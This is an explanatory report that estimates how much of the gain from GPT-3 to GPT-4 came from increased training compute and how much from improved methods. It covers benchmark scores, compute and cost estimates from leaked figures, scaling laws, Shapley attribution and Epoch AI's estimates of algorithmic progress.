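# How much of the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4 came from scale and how much from new methods

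## What changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and what it means to divide the gain

GPT-3 and GPT-4 are large language models, neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and launched GPT-4 in March 2023. In that time, language models went from uneven text completion to passing professional exams. OpenAI used far more computing power to train GPT-4 than GPT-3, several tens of times more by outside estimates, and researchers there and elsewhere found better ways to use it. How much of the improvement came from each matters for forecasting AI, because a company can run out of money for larger computers while it still has new ideas, or run out of ideas while it still has money.

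### The models

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents GPT-3 as an exercise in scale. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns), ten times as many as any earlier language model that used all its parameters on every input. It kept the approach of its predecessor, GPT-2, with what the paper calls "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the data and the length of training. All of its training was pre-training, the long stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It had no further training in answering questions or following instructions. Users gave it tasks through few-shot prompting, in which they typed some solved examples, usually between 10 and 100, then an unsolved one, and the model continued the pattern.

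GPT-3.5 is a family of models. Bommarito and Katz (2022), in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, used OpenAI's descriptions to work out how the models are related. OpenAI trained the series on a blend of text and computer code from before the last quarter of 2021. One member, code-davinci-002, was a model for completing code. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 from it by instruction tuning, which means further training on examples of instructions paired with good responses, and then improved that model to make text-davinci-003.

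In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chat model built from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year, according to the launch post. Human trainers ranked alternative replies by quality, and OpenAI trained a network called a reward model to predict their rankings. It then trained ChatGPT to produce replies that the reward model scored highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pre-training, including instruction tuning and RLHF, and a base model is one that has had no post-training.

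OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a Transformer, the same general network design as GPT-3, that accepts images as well as text, was trained on public and licensed data, and was then fine-tuned with RLHF. OpenAI withheld the model size, training compute, hardware, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. Without these inputs, anyone outside OpenAI who wants to divide the gain has to rely on outside estimates, other developers' models and experiments.

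### How large the gain was

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of nearly 16,000 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected them for *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, mostly from practice material for human exams. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, where guessing gives 25% and the researchers put expert level at roughly 89.8%. Three smaller versions of GPT-3, the largest with 13 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. But size was not the only factor, since UnifiedQA, which other researchers had fine-tuned on question-answering data, scored 48.9% with 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3.

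HumanEval tests programming with 164 handwritten Python problems. A problem counts as solved only if the generated program passes its unit tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that, with one attempt per problem, a GPT model solved none, while a model of the same size trained further on public code solved 28.8%.

The bar exam, which most American states require to practise law, is the best known of the three. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) gave the same multiple-choice section to several generations of OpenAI models.

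| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, correct answers | 43.9% | 70.0% | 86.4% | guessing 25%, experts about 90% |
| HumanEval, solved on one try | 0% | 48.1% | 67.0% | |
| Bar exam, multiple choice | 34.2% | 45.1% (ChatGPT 49.2%) | 75.7% | guessing 25%, average candidate 68% |
| Whole bar exam, out of 400 | no score | 213 | 298 | 270 passes in most states that use it |

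The scores in each column don't all come from the same model. The zero on HumanEval is from a 12-billion-parameter GPT, much smaller than the full GPT-3. The 34.2% on the bar exam is from text-davinci-001, a GPT-3 that had already had instruction tuning. OpenAI took GPT-4's MMLU and HumanEval scores from the base model but its exam scores from the version with RLHF. The gain is still large, but these differences matter a good deal for attributing it, because a single row can mix changes in size, data and post-training.

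OpenAI's most quoted number, GPT-4's bar exam percentile, also needs correcting. OpenAI placed GPT-4's score of 298 at about the 90th percentile of human candidates and GPT-3.5's 213 at about the 10th. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the 90th percentile matches charts from February sittings, when most candidates are people who failed in July. GPT-4 scored near the 68th percentile of July candidates and near the 62nd of first-time candidates. Among people who passed, Martínez gives the 45th percentile in one place and the 48th in another. GPT-3.5 also falls, to about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, so the gain is still about 60 percentile points. *Stellar or so-so?*, a VnExpress news article, reports that the original researchers reject the lower figure.

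Martínez also doubted the essay half of the score, because the graders had neither the official rubric nor the usual training in applying it, but reproduced the multiple-choice result almost exactly, at 75.6%. The multiple-choice row is therefore safer to rely on, though it still depends on the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% with a bare request to answer the question and 79.5% with worked examples and a tailored prompt. That difference is more than a quarter of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

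### Compute, loss and efficiency

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. For a dense transformer, one that uses all its parameters on every token, a rule of thumb gives it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

About two of the six operations are used to make each prediction, and four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) used an estimate of 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3. For a model with 175 billion parameters, that implies about 300 billion tokens of text.

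Pre-training directly improves the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. At each position the model spreads probability over all possible next tokens, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2 means a perplexity of about 7.4, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing at random among about seven tokens.

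Loss falls with compute in a regular way, and a formula for that regularity is a scaling law. The one that OpenAI fitted for GPT-4 has three constants:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute, c is the loss that no amount of compute removes (text is never fully predictable), and b is a small negative number, so aC^b shrinks as C grows. If b were −0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, ten times the compute would remove about a fifth of the loss above c, and the next tenfold increase would remove about a fifth of what remained. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered a prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began. The prediction closely matched GPT-4's final loss on a set of the company's own code.

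The small models in the fit used the same methodology as GPT-4, so the curve shows the effect of adding compute when the methods are fixed. It does not prove that scale produced the gain. Dividing the gain also requires knowing whether the methods of 2020 would have done as well with GPT-4's compute.

The standard way to compare training methods is by efficiency gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If the old method needs ten units of compute to reach some loss and the new one needs two, the efficiency gain is 5. A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain of its methods, which is the amount of compute the old methods would have needed to do as well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, illustrates this with a graph of capability against compute, on which a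 better method shifts the line to the left. In the simplest case, the new line runs parallel to the old one and the gain is the same at every scale.

Post-training needs a slightly different measure because it acts on a model that already exists. Davidson and colleagues call theirs the compute-equivalent gain. They estimate how much training compute the model would have needed to reach its improved score without the technique, then divide that by the compute actually used. They ran no experiments, so they often settled for a lower bound. Toolformer, for example, is a model of about 7 billion parameters that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics although GPT-3 had used 20 times the training compute, so the gain on those tests exceeds 20. Davidson and colleagues caution that a gain of 5 on one benchmark is usually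 less useful than five times the compute, because extra pre-training tends to help everywhere and a technique often helps only in its own domain.

### Why the shares depend on the order

Compute and methods often increase each other's effect, and when they do, the gain can't be divided by measuring what each added and comparing the two. For instance, asking a model to reason step by step typically helps larger models more than smaller ones.

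To see why dividing the gain is difficult, suppose four models take a test scored out of 100, one for each combination of small or large compute and old or better method.

| | Old method | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Small compute | 20 | 30 |
| Large compute | 40 | 80 |

The gain from the top left corner to the bottom right is 60 points. If compute is added first, it adds 20 points, from 20 to 40, and the method then adds the other 40. If the method is added first, it adds only 10, and compute adds the other 50. Compute therefore gets a third of the credit in one order and five-sixths in the other, from the same four scores. Compute alone is worth 20 points and the method alone is worth 10. The other 30 points appear only when both are present, so they are credited to whichever is added second.

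The Shapley decomposition, which comes from game theory, gets round this by averaging each cause's contribution over every possible order:

compute: ½ × (20 + 50) = 35 points

method: ½ × (40 + 10) = 25 points

Compute gets 58% and the method 42%, with the 30 joint points in effect split equally between them. The two shares always add up to the whole. Epoch AI applied the same idea in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) to separate scale from algorithms in pre-training, and warned that the two are hard to separate because they have historically grown together.

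The averaging is a reasonable convention, but its result depends on how the causes are grouped. If a model improves only when it has more compute, a new architecture and cleaner data together, averaging over these three causes gives compute a third of the credit. Grouping architecture and data as "methods" raises compute's share to half, though the model hasn't changed.

Many analysts use a shortcut that needs only two numbers. If compute grew by a factor K and methods brought an efficiency gain of E, effective compute grew by K × E. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so

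compute's share = log K ÷ (log K + log E)

On a logarithmic scale, if compute grew 100-fold and efficiency tenfold, compute gets two-thirds of the credit and methods one-third. Logarithms suit the subject because, under scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining avoidable loss. If the efficiency gain is the same at every scale, the order in which compute and methods are added doesn't matter, and this split matches the Shapley average of the logarithms.

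If a method's efficiency gain grows with compute, the credit is again hard to divide. Such a method is a scale-dependent improvement, and it makes the line on Epoch AI's graph steeper as well as moving it. The post gives a measured example, the Transformer against the LSTM, an older kind of network. In small experiments, the Transformer's efficiency gain was 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Going from the small LSTM to the large Transformer multiplies compute by 30 and effective compute by 30 × 26, or 780. The architecture gets 49% of the credit if the efficiency gain is measured at the large scale, but 28% if it is measured at the small scale. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are both Transformers, so this switch is not part of the gain between them, but the same arithmetic applies to other scale-dependent improvements. A published percentage for "algorithms" is therefore hard to interpret unless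 the analyst also states the scale at which the efficiency gain applies.

### Which gain

The choice of measure can matter even more than the order. InstructGPT, a GPT-3 that OpenAI put through instruction tuning and RLHF, is the extreme case. This kind of post-training aims at better replies and may not improve a model's prediction of ordinary web text, so its share of the progress measured by loss would be about zero. Davidson and colleagues estimated its compute-equivalent gain at more than 3,900 for following instructions, more than 130 on some other language benchmarks, and nothing on many more. The extra training used about 0.3% of the original compute. A factor of 3,900 is far larger than any estimate of the increase in compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so someone who cares only about instruction following could fairly give post-training most of the credit. That would not hold for exam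 marks, because the base GPT-4 and the RLHF version did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions.

The gain divides differently on other tests. On HumanEval, a change of training data raised a model's score from 0% to 28.8% with no change in size. Some tests show no gain to divide. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored 4 out of 6 on the writing section of the Graduate Record Examination, a test used for admission to US graduate schools, though on the Advanced Placement calculus exam GPT-3.5 got the lowest grade, 1, and GPT-4 got a 4. When OpenAI asked people to compare replies to 5,214 real user prompts, they preferred GPT-4's to GPT-3.5's in 70.2% of cases. Those preferences reflect knowledge, reasoning and manners in unknown proportions.

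Dividing the gain also bears on whether the period was a catch-up, meaning fast progress from using up resources that lay idle in 2020. Such progress should slow once those resources are gone. The idle resource could have been money, if companies could already have paid for far larger training runs than GPT-3's, or ideas, if researchers had already published better methods that nobody had applied to the largest models. A large share for compute is compatible with a catch-up on money, while a large share for methods points to a catch-up on ideas only if those methods existed before the period began.

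## How much more compute went into GPT-4 than into GPT-3

OpenAI used roughly 67 times as much compute to train GPT-4 as it did to train GPT-3, if the best outside estimate is right. Most of the uncertainty in that ratio comes from the GPT-4 figure, which depends on a leak. The GPT-3 figure follows from numbers that OpenAI published.

### GPT-3's training compute

The rule of thumb for estimating a dense transformer's training compute uses only its parameter and training token counts. Brown and colleagues reported 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens for GPT-3.

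6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

This ignores attention, the operation through which each token draws on earlier ones, but attention typically adds less than 10%.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s, an Nvidia chip launched in 2017. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) puts the run's electricity use at 1,287 megawatt-hours and the average power draw at 325 watts per chip, including each chip's share of the server. If cooling and power distribution added 10%, a usual figure for large cloud data centres, the run took about 3.6 million chip-hours. The cluster had 10,000 V100s, according to *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a survey of neural networks in astronomy, so the run lasted about 15 days. Each chip then averaged 24 trillion operations per second, which is 19% of the V100's peak of 125 trillion. This percentage is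 called the utilisation.

### GPT-4's training compute

Without a published size or token count, outsiders estimate GPT-4's compute from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Most public numbers for this formula trace back to SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip industry. In July 2023 Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, described the model to paying subscribers, and the details were on Twitter and Pastebin almost at once. According to a repost, *GPT-4 Tokens*, OpenAI ran about 25,000 A100s (the successor to the V100, with a peak of 312 trillion operations per second) for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% utilisation. The middle of each range gives

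25,000 × (95 × 86,400) × 312 trillion × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The low ends give 1.9 × 10²⁵ and the high ends 2.4 × 10²⁵. The leaked total is 2.15 × 10²⁵.

The same leak allows a second calculation, from the model's size. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) summarises it: GPT-4 is a mixture of experts, a network that contains 16 large blocks of about 111 billion parameters each and uses only two of them for any one token. OpenAI trained it on about 13 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb still works if it counts only the parameters in use:

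6 × 222 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That leaves out the parameters that every token passes through, so the true product would be somewhat higher and closer to the hardware estimate. The agreement is only limited evidence that the figures are right, because both calculations use numbers from one leak, and a well-informed fabricator would have made them agree too. If these numbers are right, nearly all of the extra compute went into training on more tokens, since GPT-4 used only slightly more parameters per token than GPT-3.

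Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an estimate it calculated from the training hardware and the length of the run and marks "low-precision". The error range is less clear. *Estimation*, the documentation for Epoch AI's database, uses GPT-4 as its example of a "speculative" estimate, a category with a 90% interval that extends a factor of 31 in either direction. Taken literally, that interval would mean GPT-4 used anywhere from 2 to 2,000 times as much compute as GPT-3.

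That interval is a default for a whole class of estimates and is much too wide for this one. The top end would require 25,000 A100s to run for eight years. The bottom end would mean that GPT-4 used less than a third of the compute of PaLM, a Google model from spring 2022 that took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). OpenAI would have needed a very large efficiency gain to beat the models of 2022 with so little compute. We can get a more useful range by keeping the leaked figures for chips and days and varying the utilisation, which is the hardest input for an outsider to know. At 20% utilisation, about what OpenAI managed with GPT-3, the total is 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 50%, the top of the range that Epoch AI considers typical for large runs, it is 3.2 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 would then have used between 41 and 102 times GPT-3's compute.

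The central ratio is

2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3.14 × 10²³ ≈ 67

Anthropic, a rival company whose founding team had led the training of GPT-3, gave a lower number six days before GPT-4's release. In a footnote to *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it guessed that the best models of 2023 used about 50 times more compute than GPT-3, but gave no details of the estimate. The footnote also compares GPT-3 with Claude, Anthropic's own model, so the guess may describe Claude at least as much as GPT-4. Patel and Wong wrote that OpenAI had wanted a larger increase, of 100 times.

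The disagreement over the ratio has only a small effect on compute's share of the gain, because the formula uses logarithms. If methods brought a 10-fold efficiency gain, a number chosen only for illustration, compute's share would be 63% for a ratio of 50, 65% for 67, and 67% for 100. A 31-fold error in either direction would matter, since it could put the share anywhere from about 25% to 77%.

### Where the increase came from

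The ratio of GPT-4's training compute to GPT-3's is the product of four factors. The GPT-4 column uses the middle of the leaked ranges, so its product is 69 rather than 67.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 V100s | 25,000 A100s | 2.5 |
| Peak speed per chip (trillion operations per second) | 125 | 312 | 2.5 |
| Utilisation | 19% | 34% | 1.75 |
| Length of run | 15 days | 95 days | 6.3 |
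| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 69 |
| Chip-hours | 3.6 million | 57 million | 16 |

The usual definitions of cost give dollar figures for the same chip-hours that differ by a factor of 20. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, prefer to count the value that the hardware loses during the run (the amortised cost) plus electricity. They assume that AI chips lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones arrive.

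Their inputs make it possible to cost both runs in the same way. A V100 with its share of the server and network cost about $23,800 new and was worth about $13,700 by the time GPT-3's run began. At that point it lost about 50 cents an hour. An A100 cost about $30,600 on the same basis, was worth about $17,500 when GPT-4's run began, and lost about 64 cents an hour. The hardware costs are then

GPT-3: 3.6 million chip-hours × $0.50 ≈ $1.8 million

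GPT-4: 57 million chip-hours × $0.64 ≈ $37 million

Cottier and colleagues give $40 million for GPT-4 with electricity included. They consider such estimates accurate to within a factor of three or four.

Renting hardware costs a developer more than the amortised cost of owning it. The leaked report put GPT-4's run at $63 million, assuming $1 per A100-hour. A SemiAnalysis survey of start-ups and other companies in January 2023 found a price nearer $1.50, at which the run's 57 million hours would cost $86 million. Cottier and colleagues found that public cloud prices are about twice the amortised cost on average, but they consider these prices less reliable for the largest developers, which own their hardware or negotiate private deals. They estimate that GPT-4's cluster cost about $800 million to buy outright, which is money a company must be able to raise before it can start. The amortised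 cost is better for comparing GPT-3 with GPT-4 because it counts only the part of that money used up by one model.

On the amortised measure OpenAI spent about 20 times as much on GPT-4's final run. Part of the extra spending paid for a more valuable cluster and part for using it longer, which gives three factors that multiply to the whole:

| Source of the increase | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
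|---|---|---|
| Longer run | 6.3 | 44% |
| More valuable cluster (more chips, each costing more per hour) | 3.2 | 27% |
| More computation per dollar | 3.4 | 29% |

Higher spending therefore accounts for about 70% of the increase and cheaper computation for about 30%. Computation became cheaper partly because an A100 was 2.5 times as fast as a V100 but cost only 1.3 times as much per hour, which roughly doubled the computation per dollar. The rise in utilisation multiplied it by another 1.75.

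OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 2.5 times as many chips as GPT-3 and for more than six times as long, so run length grew more than the number of chips. The usual pattern was the reverse. Epoch AI split the growth in compute since 2018 among models that were in the ten largest of their time, and found that the number of chips contributed most, growing 1.69 times a year, while run length grew 1.53 times a year. Over the 2.8 years between GPT-3 and GPT-4, those rates would give 4.3 times as many chips and runs 3.3 times as long.

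GPT-3's training run was so short that some of the increase in compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4 needed no new chips, only a longer run. If OpenAI had kept the same 10,000 V100s busy for 95 days, it could have used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2020, not far below what Google used for PaLM two years later. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* argues that runs much longer than a year are unlikely, which leaves room for only about a fourfold increase over the length of GPT-4's run.

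### The ratio against the long trend

A 67-fold increase over 2.8 years is equivalent to growth of 4.5 times a year. Epoch AI found that the compute of notable AI models grew 4.1 times a year between 2010 and May 2024, and it recommends 4 to 5 times a year as a summary of recent growth. It extrapolates from GPT-3 at those rates to estimate 1 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model in March 2023. GPT-4's compute is in the middle of that range, so growth over the whole period was on trend.

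The comparison is slightly circular, because GPT-4 is one of the models used to fit the trend line. Epoch AI also looked at what a forecaster could have predicted when GPT-3 came out. Up to June 2020, training compute grew 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times a year for the ten largest. Projecting those rates to March 2023 gives between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 falls within that range, but the range is so wide that few results would have fallen outside it.

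Training compute grew unevenly between GPT-3 and GPT-4. DeepMind's Gopher used 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than twice as much as GPT-3. PaLM used about eight times as much as GPT-3, which amounts to roughly tripling each year and is below the trend. GPT-4 used about eight times as much as PaLM and was released less than a year later.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent seven months on it before release. If it finished training GPT-3 about two months before publishing the paper, as Cottier and colleagues usually assume, its compute grew nearly sixfold a year between the two runs. The published trend uses release dates, so 4.5 times a year is the fair comparison, but OpenAI was scaling somewhat faster than those dates suggest. Its spending also grew slightly faster than the trend. Amortised cost rose twentyfold in 2.8 years, or 2.9 times a year, while Cottier and colleagues estimate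 2.4 times a year for the largest models since 2016, with a 90% interval from 2.0 to 2.9.

Language models had grown much faster before this period. According to Epoch AI, growth in the compute of the ten largest language models slowed to about five times a year around the middle of 2020, close to GPT-3's release. Before that, language models had been small compared with the biggest systems in other parts of AI, and developers were closing the gap. Anthropic estimates that compute rose about 250-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, in little over a year. Language models had caught up with the rest of the field in raw compute by the time GPT-3 appeared. The whole field could still have been drawing on previously unspent money after that. A steady growth rate doesn't rule this out, because companies can spend down a reserve at a constant pace. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that something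 similar explains the faster growth between 2010 and 2018, when researchers were running small experiments although far larger ones were affordable.

### Experiments, failed runs and engineering

The ratio of 67 compares only the final training runs. OpenAI also used compute for smaller models, trial runs, failed attempts and evaluation. For GPT-3, the seven smaller versions in the paper took 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, 14% as much as the main run, and the total overhead was almost certainly larger.

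Other developers have disclosed more. Meta's researchers estimated that OPT-175B, their replication of GPT-3, cost roughly twice as much in total as its largest run. For BLOOM, an open model of similar size, the final run took 37% of the project's energy. From cases like these, Cottier and colleagues estimate that total development compute is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2.

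If the multiplier was the same for both models, it cancels and the ratio stays at 67. If it was 1.2 for one and 4 for the other, the ratio of total compute would be about 20 or about 220, depending on which model had the larger multiplier. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the amortised hardware cost of development rose from $4 million for GPT-3 to $90 million for GPT-4, but they drew the multiplier for both models from the same distribution. We therefore can't tell from their figures whether OpenAI experimented more for GPT-4, relative to the size of the final run. This matters for attribution because better methods come from experiments. Counting all compute as "scale" and all ideas as "methods" leaves out the compute used to find the ideas. It also leaves out the researchers' work. The number of credited contributors rose from 25 to 284, and staff made up between 29% and 49% of development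 cost for the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail.

Engineering is harder to classify as scale or new methods. Because the chips in a cluster work in step, one failure can stop the whole run until engineers restart it from the last saved copy. The BLOOM team had one or two chip failures a week on 384 A100s. At the same rate, 25,000 A100s would fail roughly 10 to 20 times a day. According to the leaked account of GPT-4, its low utilisation was partly due to an "absurd number of failures" that forced restarts.

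OpenAI also had to split the model to fit the hardware. According to the leaked account, it split the arithmetic of each layer across eight chips and the stack of layers into 15 consecutive groups, so 120 chips held one copy of the model and 25,000 chips could hold about 200 copies, each processing different text. OpenAI said a key challenge of the project was developing infrastructure and optimisation methods that behave predictably at very different scales. This work doesn't lower the loss at a given amount of compute, so it doesn't count as an efficiency gain, but the larger run would have been impossible without it.

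The compute ratio includes some engineering gains. When OpenAI raised utilisation from about 19% to 34%, it got 1.75 times as many operations from the same hardware, which count as more scale in the FLOP total. An analyst could instead classify this gain as better method. In the earlier illustration, with a compute ratio of 67 and an efficiency gain of 10, that would reduce compute's share from 65% to 56%.

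## What comparisons of published models show

OpenAI used about 67 times as much compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-3, so compute's share of the gain depends on how much the methods improved in the same period. OpenAI has not published that number, so outsiders estimate it from models whose developers did publish their size, training data and scores. The best-known estimate implies about a 17-fold efficiency gain between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which gives compute about 60% of the improvement from pre-training. That estimate is very uncertain, and the method behind it has a bias that could make it too high or too low.

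### A halving time of about eight months

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, mostly from papers, and evaluated 25 models themselves. For about 231 models, they had the publication date, number of parameters, training data size and perplexity on a standard text, all of which the analysis needs. The standard texts were two collections of Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older body of English. Researchers have tested language models on these texts for many years, so they can compare a model from 2014 with one from 2022. To stop a few papers from dominating the result, the main analysis includes at most three models per paper.

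The starting point is a scaling law that DeepMind researchers published in 2022:

L = c + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is due to limited data. As before, c is the loss that cannot be removed, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from real models.

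This formula has no place for better methods, so Ho and colleagues added one. They assumed that every year of progress makes each parameter and each token count for more, at a constant rate:

effective parameters = N × e^(g₁ × t)

effective data = D × e^(g₂ × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g₁ and g₂ are the rates of progress. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two rates add up. The compute needed to reach a fixed loss then halves at regular intervals:

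halving time = ln 2 ÷ (g₁ + g₂)

The fit estimates each rate by comparing the effect of time with the effect of size. In the first version of the paper, ten times as much data lowers the data term by about 9%. One year of better methods lowers it by about 3.5%, which is the same effect as using 2.5 times as much data. For parameters, a year of better methods has the same effect as an increase of only about 6%. Together the two rates give a halving time of a little under nine months.

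Ho and colleagues then repeated the fit on resampled data. The median halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Neither time effect is statistically significant on its own, because in resamples where one is larger the other is smaller, but their sum was positive in 95.2% of resamples.

They also tried about 90 variants of the formula, including some in which progress changes the exponents, and compared how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The variant they chose accounts for about 91% of the variation among those models. It drops c, the irreducible loss, because their data give little information about its value.

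The version that Ho and colleagues published at NeurIPS has a much wider range. Their preferred formula now gives 6.1 months, and pooling the different formulas gives 7.5 months, with an interval from 1.7 to 22.5. The abstract rounds this to about 8 months, with an interval of around 2 to 22 months that is labelled 90% there but 95% in the text. The first version's range, about 5 to 14 months, reflects the uncertainty within one formula. The later range also includes the uncertainty about which formula is right, so it better reflects how little the data can settle.

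OpenAI published GPT-3 and GPT-4 34 months apart. The halving times translate into an efficiency gain over those months, and the logarithmic formula then gives compute's share:

| Halving time | Efficiency gain in 34 months | Compute's share of the pre-training gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months (low end, NeurIPS version) | about 130,000 | 26% |
| 4.5 months (low end, first version) | 190 | 45% |
| 6.1 months (preferred formula, NeurIPS version) | 48 | 52% |
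| 8.4 months (median, first version) | 17 | 60% |
| 14.3 months (high end, first version) | 5 | 72% |
| 22 months (high end, NeurIPS version) | 3 | 80% |

The top row is not believable. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fastest rates in their intervals, and they found no gain as large as 10,000 in their data, which spans more than a decade. Even without that row, the range is wide enough that either compute or methods could have contributed more.

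### Why the published shares don't apply directly

The same study has a table of shares, and people who cite it sometimes take the most striking row as an answer to the question about GPT-4. Ho and colleagues used the Shapley decomposition to divide the predicted fall in perplexity between pairs of models. These are some of the results in the first version:

| From | To | Larger model | More data | Better use of parameters and data |
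|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 18.9% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 | 48.7% | 46.3% | 4.9% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 56.8% | 35.9% | 7.2% |
| Transformer (2018) | Gopher | 56.1% | 31.1% | 12.8% |

Ho and colleagues estimate that scale accounts for about 93% of the progress from the 2018 Transformer to GPT-3, and efficiency for about 7%. The NeurIPS version of their paper gives almost the same split, but they say there that the values are for illustration only. Neither version has a table row for GPT-3 to GPT-4.

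The 93% is a poor guide to the later period because it comes from the years when language models were growing fastest, before their growth slowed around the time of GPT-3. Compute grew enormously in those years, and methods had little time to improve. Efficiency's share rises from 7% to 13% in the last row, which includes Gopher, a model that appeared a year and a half after GPT-3 and used less than twice its compute.

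We can roughly calculate the missing row from the fitted constants. According to the leaked figures, GPT-4 used about 43 times as many training tokens as GPT-3 and 1.3 times as many parameters per token. That much extra data would lower the data term by about 14%, and 34 months of better methods would lower it by about 10%. Scale and better methods would each change the parameter term by only one or two per cent. Measured in logarithms, scale accounts for about 60% of the change in each term and better methods for about 40%, the same split as in the table of halving times.

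This calculation applies the formula far outside the range of most of the data behind it. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. The top of that range is about a thirtieth of GPT-3's compute and a two-thousandth of GPT-4's. If efficiency gains differ between small and large runs, the average rate for small models is weak evidence about GPT-4. Epoch AI now suspects that a few scale-dependent improvements, together with better data, explain much of the measured rate.

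The study's halving time also reflects the switch to the Transformer, which GPT-3 already used. More than half of the models in the study are not Transformers, and Ho and colleagues estimate that the switch was worth a factor of about 7 in compute, or roughly a fifth of all the progress since 2014. Without that fifth, the halving time would be about 10.5 months and compute's share of the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4 about 65%. But when they allowed the rate of progress to change at the start of a given year, they found no slowdown after 2018. If anything, progress became slightly faster, which suggests that other improvements took the Transformer's place.

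Part of the measured progress may also come from longer contexts. Models predict the next token better when they can read more of the text before it, and developers kept increasing how much their models could read at once. By the study's rough calculation, the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts could have been 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from all algorithmic progress. Longer contexts do improve models, but that's different from training the same model with less compute.

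Finally, the study measures only how well models predict text. It doesn't test knowledge, reasoning or programming, and it deliberately leaves out post-training. Its 60% is therefore an estimate of how much of base models' improvement at predicting the next token came from compute. That figure can't be compared directly with bar exam results or with users' preferences for one reply over another.

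### The bias from developers' choices

The formula behind the eight-month figure makes efficiency depend only on the date. If that were literally true, every developer would have equally good methods at any given moment. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption can distort the estimate badly. The argument is easiest to follow with data alone, leaving aside the model's size and the irreducible loss. After taking logarithms, the true relationship is

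ln L = constant − β ln D − βg × t − βε

Here g is the yearly rate of progress, as before, and ε is how far a developer is ahead of or behind the average for that date. A researcher fitting the formula knows the loss, the amount of data and the date, but not ε.

This would be harmless if ε had nothing to do with the amount of data. However, developers don't choose their training runs at random. They try their methods in small experiments first, and then decide how much to spend on the large run. The result depends on which way that decision goes:

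- Suppose developers with better methods also use more data. Their models have a low loss for two reasons, but the fit counts the whole improvement as an effect of data. Data then looks more powerful than it is. Since a year of progress is worth whatever amount of data has the same effect, progress looks slower than it is.
- Suppose developers with better methods use less data, because they can already release the leading model without a huge run. Data then looks weaker than it is, and progress looks faster.

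Whitfill proves that, under mild conditions, the bias always has the opposite sign to the correlation between data and ε. That correlation could plausibly be positive, because a company with a strong data-engineering team probably has good algorithms too, or negative, because a company that is already ahead has less reason to scale up.

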